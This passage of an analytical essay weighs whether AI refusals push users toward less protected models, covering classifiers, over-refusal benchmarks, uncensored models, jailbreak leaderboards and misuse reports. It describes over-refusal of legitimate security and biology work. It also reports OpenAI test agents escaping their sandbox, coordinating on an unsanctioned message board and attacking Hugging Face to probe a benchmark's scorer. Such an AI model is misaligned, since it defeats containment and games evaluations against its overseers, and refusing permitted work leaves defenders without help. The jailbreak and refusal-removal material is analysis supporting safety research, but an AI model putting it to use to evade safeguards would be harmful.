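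Purdue was also the only legal maker of OxyContin, and it stopped supplying the old tablet to every pharmacy in the country at once. People who wanted the old version could not get it from a competitor, so they had to change drugs, find a way round the new design or stop. No AI developer controls supply in this way. One that adds a filter changes one product among many, and the users it refuses can often find a nearly identical service elsewhere. Switching is therefore easier than it was for OxyContin users, but also less dangerous, because the next service may have much the same safeguards.

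## Legitimate users who are refused and go elsewhere

Someone with a legitimate purpose can switch models after a refusal as easily as an attacker can. If a security engineer finds a good substitute, the refusal does less damage because the work still gets done, whereas an attacker who finds one reduces the safeguard's benefit. Refusals do the most damage to people who have urgent work and no good substitute. The growing supply of capable open-weight models therefore makes safeguards less effective against attackers but also less harmful to everyone else. In the formula for a safeguard's effect, it raises s and hB but lowers c, the average harm from refusing a harmless request.

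### Why classifiers refuse harmless requests

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weak points. The testers use much the same techniques as criminals, but they have permission, which a model usually can't check. Security professionals call such techniques "dual use" because they serve both attack and defence.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories for the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations.

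| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, writing malware, smuggling out stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better control who gets access |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
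| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones, so even an accurate classifier refuses many harmless requests. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier catches 99 of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It refuses about 10,000 harmless requests along with the 99 harmful ones.

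Anthropic also refuses some harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to miss fewer harmful ones. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a trick that fools the classifier only slightly unlocks only requests in the margin, which are of little use to an attacker. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

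Anthropic then tightened the classifiers further. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 point out software flaws, which led to the model's brief suspension in June. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time. This probably prevented very little harm, because Anthropic's own tests showed that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and anyone the classifier turned away could use one of those instead. But the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which interrupts programmers doing legitimate work.

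Some mistaken refusals are harder to explain as caution. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for interesting patterns in the new settings for git hooks. Git hooks are small scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves changes to a project. Claude Code refused and cited Anthropic's usage policy.

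### How much Fable 5 refused

Benchmark results roughly show how much the margin covered when Fable 5 came out. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, includes results from Vals AI, which scored the model in two ways. It first let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer whatever Fable 5 declined, then counted every refusal as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18 percent to 55.56 percent, which took Fable 5 from second place to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index of economically useful tasks, the score barely fell, from 75.14 percent to 74.92 percent.

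The refusals were concentrated in a few fields. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of exam questions about biology and cybersecurity. Nobody was trying to do harm with these questions, so the results are fairly direct evidence of over-refusal, though people's everyday requests may be quite different.

The two GPQA scores also show that some users lost little. The gap of almost 38 points consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. This "fallback" to an Opus model happens automatically in Anthropic's apps, but developers who use the API have to set it up themselves. A fallback also displaces the user, but the company chooses where they go. The user gets a less capable model but stays on a service that Anthropic monitors, which is better for safety than sending them to a competitor or a downloaded model.

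Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* warns that cybersecurity users should still expect "high fallback rates" in Fable 5.2, the current version, even though the model can help with routine security tasks. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a harmless question about a dangerous file can trigger a block. Anthropic doesn't charge for blocked cybersecurity requests, but it does charge for biology requests that it blocks before the model produces any output. Its stated reason is that false alarms are rarer in biology.

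Anthropic's biology safeguard was even blunter at first. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks to Opus by about 85 percent in its tests. Fable 5 can now explain people's lab results, but it still hands over professional work in virology, toxicology and drug design.

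A calculation shows why a developer might start with a wide margin in biology. The hypothetical safeguard described earlier turns away 1,000 harmful attempts and 50,000 harmless requests. Cutting the harmless refusals by 85 percent would prevent 4.25 units of harm. Each harmful attempt that slipped through the looser classifier would add 0.0076 units, which is the 0.010 it would cause on the original model minus the average of 0.0024 it would have caused anyway through displacement. The looser classifier would therefore reduce total harm unless it let through about 560 or more of the 1,000 harmful attempts. But if each attempt were a hundred times as harmful on both models, letting through just six would cancel the gain. A developer that doesn't yet know how many would slip through has good reason to be cautious about biological weapons, and much less reason with ordinary hacking.

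### The Hugging Face incident

The best-known case of a safeguard obstructing defenders began in July 2026, when the model-sharing platform Hugging Face discovered an intruder in its internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that AI agents carried out from start to finish. The intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two flaws in the site's dataset-processing software, which let it run its own code on one of the company's machines. It then collected credentials and spread through several groups of internal servers over a weekend.

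Hugging Face noticed the break-in partly because it used a language model to sort through security alerts. Its staff then had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. With its help, they took hours instead of the usual days to reconstruct the attack, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys.

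The 16 July disclosure did not name the hosted models. Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which, in Hugging Face's words, "refused a large part of that work". Falling back from Fable to Opus would therefore not have solved the problem.

Hugging Face did not yet know whose model had attacked it. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models try to find and exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and run them without the classifiers it uses for customers.

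The models had no direct internet access in the test environment. They got out through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied them with program files, then took control of an application that another company's customer had left unsecured and used it as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem connected to ExploitGym or a related benchmark.

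METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives a slightly different motive in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and that 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its staff did not connect the agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public.

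### How much damage the refusals did

Supporters of open-weight models quickly cited the incident. Andrew Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026) makes their case most strongly: a closed model carried out the attack, guardrails kept other closed models from helping the defence, and an open-weight model helped instead. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" (quoted in Forlini, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026).

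The refusals were a nuisance, but the investigation succeeded and there is little evidence that they made the attack worse. Cisco Talos, the research group of a company that sells security products, writes that the refusals delayed Hugging Face's response. In its disclosure, Hugging Face neither estimates the time lost nor attributes further damage to the delay. It was also unusually well equipped to cope, with computers that could run a large model and staff who work with open-weight models every day. A hospital with the same logs might have lost days, so the incident is better evidence that refusals could harm other organisations than that they harmed Hugging Face.

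Switching also meant that Hugging Face never had to send the attacker's data, or the stolen credentials in it, to anyone else, because GLM-5.2 ran on the company's own machines. That would have been a good reason to use an open-weight model even if Anthropic's models had answered every question. Some security teams will presumably switch for this reason alone, so it would be wrong to attribute every switch to safeguards.

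Ng's point about the attacker is weaker than it looks. The attacking models were closed, but OpenAI had deliberately run them without their usual protections, so their behaviour is little evidence of whether those protections would stop an ordinary attacker. If anything, it shows why a developer would want them.

Hugging Face was more cautious than its supporters. It complained that the safeguards could not tell an incident responder from an attacker, and advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. But it added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, telling Forlini that tools that refuse to examine malicious code are dangerous during an attack. He may be right, but his company's business depends on open models.

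The refusals look like mistakes by Anthropic's own categories, since log analysis, incident response and the study of malware are on its list of benign uses, which it doesn't intend to block. Most likely, the classifiers reacted to the material in the logs instead of the task. Logs of a real attack are full of material from the prohibited list, such as the commands an intruder uses to control the machines it has taken over. Fixing this requires a classifier that can recognise a defender's task, which may be difficult because an attacker could easily claim to be analysing a log.

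A second case is less clearly a mistake. Ng's *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026) describes how his team asked two hosted models to look for security flaws in OpenWorker, the team's own open-source agent. GPT-5.6 Sol mapped out possible attacks and then refused to continue. Claude Code, running Fable 5, tried to hand the work to a less capable model. The team completed the review with the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 instead. Anthropic intends to partly block searches for security flaws because they are dual-use, and someone could run the same search to attack a program's users. OpenWorker's code was public, so a model had no way to verify that the request came from its developers.

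Ng argues that refusing to help people find flaws in their own code has no security benefit. This is true of his team's request, but a classifier has to apply the same rule to everyone who sends a similar request, including attackers. Whether the rule is worthwhile depends on how much it hinders those attackers. If GLM-5.2 can do the job just as well, the rule barely hinders them. Sacks similarly said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily.

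Anthropic accepts a version of this principle. It aims to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find, and considers it beneficial to let Fable 5 find and fix the rest. The disagreement is about how wide the safety margin around that limit should be. The limit also moves each time a better open-weight model comes out. More of what a classifier blocks becomes available elsewhere, so without updates the classifier prevents less misuse while refusing just as many harmless requests. Open-weight models have recently been several months behind in hacking, which suggests that developers should review these limits at least every few months.

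### Roleplay on open-weight models

Unlike Ng and Hugging Face, most users don't explain why they switched and leave only records of which models they use. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published analysis of such records. It covers more than 100 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) handled by OpenRouter, a service through which people can send requests to hundreds of models.

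Roleplay, which includes interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters, accounted for about 52 percent of the tokens that open-weight models handled. Programming came next, with 15 to 20 percent. Closed models handled about 70 percent of all roleplay tokens in May 2025 but 42 percent by late 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that open-weight models appeal to roleplay users partly because content filters restrict these models less.

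This fits the idea that refusals drive people away, but it is weak evidence for it. Open-weight models are also cheaper and easier to customise, as Aubakirova and colleagues note, and their share of all OpenRouter traffic grew to about a third over the same period. The researchers had no access to the text of prompts or answers, so they could not see whether anyone had switched after a refusal. The falling share also doesn't show that people left, because closed models would lose share if their roleplay traffic stayed the same while new users started on open-weight models.

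OpenRouter's customers are not typical either, since they chose a service whose main attraction is its range of models. The study leaves out everyone who uses a company's own app or runs a model at home. Its categories come from software that sorted about 0.25 percent of prompts, from customers who had agreed to share data for a discount. The study is also inconsistent in places. The caption to its chart of roleplay traffic describes an even split between Chinese and other open-weight models, but in the figures given in the text, the Chinese share is roughly a third of the other group's. Three of its five authors work for OpenRouter, which benefits when people use many models, and the other two work for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

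Even if filters explained the whole shift, most of it would be harmless, because most roleplay hurts nobody. The shift could still do harm indirectly, because someone who leaves a carefully monitored service after it interrupts an innocent story will probably take later requests elsewhere too, including any harmful ones. The OpenRouter figures can't show how often this happens.

A better test would be to count where an app's users went after it tightened its rules on a known date, as researchers did for the communities banned from Reddit. Two obvious candidates are AI Dungeon and Character.AI. AI Dungeon, a game in which a language model continues the player's story, tightened its content rules in 2021. Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, restricted its use by minors in 2025. Claims that these rules pushed users towards less careful services are plausible, but no well-known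 study has measured migration from either app. The OpenRouter study can't measure it either, because its data on categories begin in May 2025 and its coverage ends that November.

The Character.AI case would be especially useful to study. A teenager who moves to a companion app with weaker protections might be worse off than before. If enough teenagers moved, displacement alone could cause a backfire, but some may have stopped using such apps.

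### Verified access for defenders

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to defenders' complaints by checking who is asking. If a classifier can't tell a penetration tester from a criminal by their requests, the company can verify the tester's identity in advance and relax the safeguards on that account. This could remove much of the harm from wrongful refusals without changing much for the general public, because the most damaging refusals probably affect a fairly small number of professionals.

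OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak Access and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI tells individuals to check that they have an eligible plan, a verified identity and extra account security, including hardware keys (small devices that prove who is logging in). Organisations can apply too. OpenAI decides whether to approve each request after considering the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and how much the applicant could contribute to cybersecurity more widely. It brought Hugging Face into the programme after the July attack.

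Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers and covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic says that people don't need it for everyday work such as reviewing code or sorting security alerts, but may need it to test exploits or carry out authorised break-ins. Organisations that use its API or Enterprise plan can apply for any tier, while customers on smaller plans can apply only for Defense Access. Anthropic's instructions for applicants also limit independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, to that tier. Applicants must describe their security work, provide details for verification and confirm that they have suitable security controls.

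Anthropic has set up a similar programme for life scientists. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* promises $35 million in credits for work that includes fixing flaws in open-source software, whose maintainers often have little money.

Some legitimate users still can't get verified. On OpenAI's forum, *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification* describes a user who lost access when the account left an eligible paid plan, and then could not get verified again. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another user's work email address did not qualify for the required account security, and the user failed verification with a personal one. A support agent told a third applicant, in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, that the process did not allow retries or appeals.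 These complaints show that a real professional can fail verification and have no clear way to fix the problem, but not how often verification fails, because people post on such forums when something has gone wrong.

Verification also doesn't help organisations that can't let data leave their own systems. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form that was online in April 2026, excluded customers with "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Even if Anthropic has since changed this rule, a verified customer still has to send the logs of an attack to Anthropic's servers, which Hugging Face avoided by running its own model.

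Companies with security teams can get verified before they need help, but a small business may first learn that verification programmes exist when a model refuses to help it respond to a break-in already under way. It is also unlikely to have the hardware to run a large open-weight model. It could pay another company to host one, if someone on the staff knows that this is possible and is willing to send the logs to a provider the business has not had time to check.

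## Malicious users who choose a less protected model

An attacker who gets a refusal can easily find a downloadable model that rarely refuses or a hosted model with weaker safeguards. Showing that attackers actually switch is much harder, because each company can monitor only its own service. In a few published cases, an attacker seems to have continued elsewhere, but in more of them the attacker made an effort to keep using the same service.

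### Models with their refusals removed

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) is the first large survey of uncensored models. A script searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" or "jailbreak". It found 8,608 repositories, most of which hold a single model. The count is rough because the search terms included "roleplay", which people also use for models that still refuse, and because the search would miss models uploaded without any of these words.

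The study then tested 20 of the modified models on unsafe requests, including some for election disinformation and help with crimes. The modified models complied with 80.0 percent of requests on average, while unmodified models complied with 19.2 percent. Size made little difference, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models with 70 billion.

More than half of the repositories use the GGUF file format, which helps large models run on ordinary computers by using main memory as well as the graphics card. Removing a model's refusals is also cheap. In 2024, one team stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Most users don't have to do this themselves, because a few prolific uploaders do it for them. The top 5 percent of uploaders account for over 60 percent of downloads.

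None of this shows how many people use uncensored models, or how many switched to them after another model refused a request. Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person may add a download each time they start a new cloud computer. Few providers host these models, so most users have to run them themselves. The study found one uncensored model among 529 on OpenRouter in October 2025.

The survey leaves out image generators, which people routinely use to make fraudulent deepfakes and pornography. These models are generally smaller than language models, so people much more commonly alter them and run them at home. Far more people can probably use a local substitute to make deepfakes than to do tasks that need a language model.

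A model that complies with a dangerous request may still lack the knowledge to help. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) measures both compliance and knowledge. It multiplies a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry or hacking by the share of dangerous requests in the same field that the model complies with. The "safety gap" is how much this score rises when someone removes the model's safeguards.

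Their main example was Meta's Llama 3 family, which ranges from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous biology requests, but compliance rose to as much as 95 percent after the researchers removed the safeguards. Accuracy increased with size, from around 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. At 95 percent compliance, those accuracies would give scores of about 0.52 and 0.81, while most of the original models scored below 0.05. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models followed the same pattern.

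So the gap widens as models grow because larger models contain more knowledge, even though size has little effect on how readily a modified model complies. This makes ordinary refusal tests misleading for open-weight models. A developer could report the same low compliance for every new model while the version an attacker gets by removing the refusals becomes more capable. In the formula for a safeguard's effect, hB, the harm per displaced attempt, would then rise without any change in the published safety scores.

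The score is only a proxy because the multiple-choice questions are harmless in themselves, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model might do worse on dangerous ones. One of their two methods for removing safeguards made answers to trivia questions noticeably worse, though the damage was smaller in larger models and the other method caused almost none. They tested only two model families, both with fairly basic safeguards. Models trained without dangerous material would probably show a smaller gap.

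### Hosted models that are easy to jailbreak

An attacker who doesn't want to run a model locally can look for a hosted one with weak safeguards. The *AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, shows how much the choice of model matters. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI tested leading models from four companies on 360 harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

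The testers tried 1,500 jailbreaks. A computer assembled 1,000 of them at random from known tricks, and an experienced tester put together the other 500. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the requests in at least one of the five fields.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones | Average cost of finding one at random |
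|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

FAR.AI estimates that the cost of breaking these models varies by more than a hundredfold. One of the low estimates, $58, is for a universal method, meaning one that works on most questions in a field, so the cost per question is even lower. An attacker with some experience could expect to pay less than $58, since more than three-quarters of the expert's attempts on Grok 4.5 were universal.

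A company's protection can also be uneven across fields. Ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal for biology on Grok 4.3, but none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was no better or was worse. Someone looking for help with explosives therefore has different good substitutes from someone interested in viruses.

The improvement in biology may be smaller than it appears. FAR.AI used automated graders to judge whether jailbreaks succeeded. When checked against human judgements, the graders rarely counted a refusal as a success but missed about a third of the real successes in biology. If they missed that many here, a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score around 67 percent, below the 75 percent needed to count. The graders did find ten biology jailbreaks on the older model, so the change probably reflects some real progress.

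Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still be vulnerable despite the "None found" result. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which take more resources but can be especially effective against well-protected models. The tests also covered only plain conversations, not models acting as agents.

FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for all frontier models. No known or easily discovered version of these jailbreaks should let users reliably get help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Companies could meet the standard with defences that their competitors already use and describe publicly, such as separate filters for inputs and outputs and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

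This is a sensible target because it would remove the hosted models that attackers can most easily switch to, without requiring new technology. It would do much less about open-weight models, whose users can switch off any filter. If every hosted model met the standard, a persistent attacker would have to work harder to misuse one of them or run a model on a private computer, where no host could stop him.

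### What attackers did after a refusal or a ban

AI companies regularly publish accounts of the misuse they have found, and many describe people who used more than one model. Using several models does not by itself show displacement. According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), foreign groups that OpenAI banned typically planned their schemes with ChatGPT and carried them out with other models. A Russian group used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for another company's video generator. Several Chinese-language accounts used it to improve phishing software that they wanted to run on DeepSeek. These groups were using different tools for different tasks, and nothing in these examples suggests that a refusal drove any of them away.

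OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives a better example. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on a campaign that was clearly the same one and had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

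The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but it isn't clear that another model replaced ChatGPT. The user's programme had at least hundreds of staff and also ran DeepSeek and Qwen models on its own computers. One of those models may have written the plan, but a colleague could also have finished it by hand, since the user had already given ChatGPT a detailed six-part outline.

The campaign achieved very little. Its YouTube videos had single-digit view counts, and most of its posts on X got no response. According to the user's own report, social media platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. The failure is weak evidence that ChatGPT's refusal helped, since campaigns of this kind often fail anyway.

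Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including one in which a user may have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. After OpenAI tipped off Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, Anthropic found a Kenyan operator using Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50. The tip suggests that the operator, or people connected with him, had kept returning to OpenAI after being banned. He might have turned to Claude as a result, or been using both all along. Anthropic found no sign that the tweets reached any real audience.

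In another case, a consultant in Mali used Claude to program a phone surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The plan from the start was for the finished system to use a local model, and it runs on the service's own computers, so he needed Claude only while building it. Anthropic banned him, which ended his development work but left the system running.

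Many of Anthropic's other attackers stayed on Claude and changed something else:

- An operator in Bangladesh who produced fake news rotated through 29 accounts.
- Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location, because Anthropic blocks access from Iran.
- A French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use someone else's paid account.
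- Chinese security staff reworded a request that Claude had refused, and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control".

One group of Russian-speaking criminals tried more than a dozen ways to access a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed each time.

These people may have persisted because they thought Claude was so much better than the alternatives that it was worth stealing for. If so, a safeguard that really kept them out would have left them worse off. Or they may have stayed because the safeguards were easy to evade, since rewording a request takes a minute. In that case, the low rate of switching comes from weak safeguards, and better ones would cause more switching. Each explanation is probably true of some people. The group that pursued an unreleased model clearly cared about quality, while someone writing tweets in batches of 50 probably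 just used what he had.

The reports can't show how common switching is, because they omit the people who switched. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a note by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that skilled attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring. Attackers who never used Claude won't appear in Anthropic's figures. Google calls language models essential tools for government-backed attackers, so a refusal probably wouldn't make many of them give up on AI.

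Almost all the misuse Anthropic describes involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case involving the more heavily protected Fable and Mythos models was an attempt at distillation. This may be a sign of displacement, with attackers avoiding Fable because of its safeguards. However, the public could not use Fable until June, near the end of the period, so most of these operations probably began before it was available.

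### The loss of visibility

When an attacker moves to a local model, the first host can no longer see what he is doing, and nobody else can either. A host that sees misuse can close accounts, learn from the misuse, and warn other companies. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and used the results to update its classifiers. The tip about Kenya was possible only because two hosts could each see part of what was happening.

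Hosts sometimes see alarming requests. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes someone who asked Claude to help write a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Claude's safeguards blocked the request. A person could write a grant application with almost any language model, or with none, so the refusal probably prevented little. Knowing that someone intended to do the research may have been more useful, and nobody would have known if the applicant had used a model on their own computer.

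Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if governments restrict access to AI models without offering a supervised alternative, activity will move from places that someone can at least partly audit to places with almost no oversight. The restrictions would then reduce visibility without a matching reduction in risk.

Most of his evidence is about other things. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in violation of American export controls, which shows that people will evade a ban on hardware when the rewards are large enough. He also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited. Most of those employees were presumably trying to get their work done faster. They were also using public AI tools, which generally have a host, so the AI companies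 could still see their activity even though their employers couldn't.

Gomes's remaining evidence is that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free software makes it easy to run many of them on a home computer. This shows that attackers could switch to local models, though the survey of uncensored models shows it more directly. Gomes gives no example of an attacker who switched because a hosted model had refused. His argument is also about restricting access to the models themselves, which is much broader than a refusal, because someone whose harmful request Claude refuses can still use Claude for everything else.

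A host may still be able to watch an attacker after refusing one of his requests. OpenAI learned that the campaign against Takaichi had gone ahead when the user came back to ChatGPT to have his report polished. He apparently saw no reason to move all his work elsewhere after one refusal. A ban cuts the attacker off from a capable model, but it also stops the host from learning more by watching him, unless he opens a new account that the host recognises. A host that is worried about losing sight of attackers should therefore worry more about its bans than about its refusals.

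Visibility also prevents harm only if the host acts in time. Anthropic banned the Malian consultant after he had built his surveillance system. In one of its Chinese cases, Claude helped across many sessions before anyone intervened, and Anthropic admits that its safeguards "did not perform uniformly". Hackers stole more than a terabyte of data from one company before Anthropic banned them. No one outside these companies knows what share of misuse they catch before it does damage. Refusals can backfire by driving people away only if that share is large, as the earlier arithmetic showed, and these cases give little reason to think it is.

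### When a weaker model is good enough

Critics of the displacement argument usually reply that a worse tool, more effort and a few months' delay all reduce harm, even if every attacker eventually finds a substitute. Studies of crime generally support this, since they usually find that displacement is only partial. Whether it holds for AI depends on how much a better model would help with the attacker's task.

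For scams and propaganda, a better model often adds almost nothing. In one fraud network that OpenAI broke up, the scammers mostly used ChatGPT to translate their messages, which an open-weight model can do well. OpenAI also compared social media posts that one operation had generated in a single batch. Some received tens of thousands of views and others almost none, apparently because some of the accounts posting them were far more popular. A better model would not have found an audience for the posts that almost no one viewed. For work like this, hB is about the same as hA, so the offset from displacement is roughly the share of attackers who switch.

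More worryingly, the gap has also been small in some tests of dangerous biology. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites OpenAI's August 2025 results on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. The Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well.

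If the test is a reasonable measure, someone refused by the closed model would have lost almost nothing by switching, provided they could get the open-weight model to comply. But the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance, so the test may have been too easy to distinguish good models from better ones. Closed models have also improved a lot since then. A would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and practice, which a model can't supply. The result is a good reason to doubt that one company's refusals do much to keep this knowledge from attackers. It is weaker evidence about long projects, where a more capable model could help more.

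In hacking, the value of delaying attackers' access to the best models depends on the kind of attack. Finding an unknown flaw in well-defended software takes the best models available, so a delay of several months lets defenders with access to those models find and fix the flaw first. Most attacks are more ordinary. Anthropic reports that none of the hacking operations it describes depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers relied on stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and used Claude to work faster and target more victims at once.

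For these attacks, the benefit of delay runs out quickly. If Lee and Barry's estimate is right, the best open-weight model of October 2026 was about as good at hacking as the best closed models of March or April. Several of the operations that Anthropic describes took place around then or earlier, with Claude models that were not Anthropic's strongest. Someone planning a similar attack today could probably carry it out with a downloaded model on owned or rented hardware. A safeguard that kept such a person off Claude would have left them with a clearly worse tool early in the year, but by December it may only have added some setup work.

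Attackers can also combine uncensored and safeguarded models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that produced ransomware by having an uncensored model write a basic version and a more capable, safeguarded model refine it. The safeguarded model would presumably have refused to write it from scratch. An attacker can therefore use an uncensored model for the part of a job that a hosted service refuses, then return to the service for the rest, and the result may be better than the uncensored model could have produced alone.

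## Outputs and safety data that pass into weaker models

Developers also use hosted models to build the models that attackers switch to. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, may make a rival developer's model more capable without making it safer.

### Why ability transfers more easily than restraint

A student model learns to produce text like its training data. A developer who wants a better programming model sends the teacher model programming tasks. The teacher seldom has reason to refuse these, so the data contain almost no refusals. The developer will probably delete any that appear, because a refusal is useless as a worked example. The teacher's classifiers, account checks and bans aren't part of its answers, so a student can't learn them by imitating text.

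Most student models already have some refusal training, but further training can overwrite it, since a set of programming answers, for instance, contains no examples of refusing. The student's developer can add safety training afterwards, but this costs money, and the developer decides what the model should refuse.

### The campaigns against Claude

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but by its account the companies got in through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. The companies mainly wanted to copy Claude's skill at programming, reasoning and using software tools.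 When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

DeepSeek also had Claude answer questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways Chinese censors would accept. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek did this to train its own models to avoid such topics. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude to teach its models a kind of restraint that doesn't prevent misuse.

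None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, did answer a similar charge in July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had used Claude Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. Xia joked that Moonshot must have set a world record, since Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Anthropic had first released Fable 5 in June, before its suspension, so the gap was somewhat longer, but a few weeks is still very little time to build a leading model. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also saw a lack of evidence for the claim.

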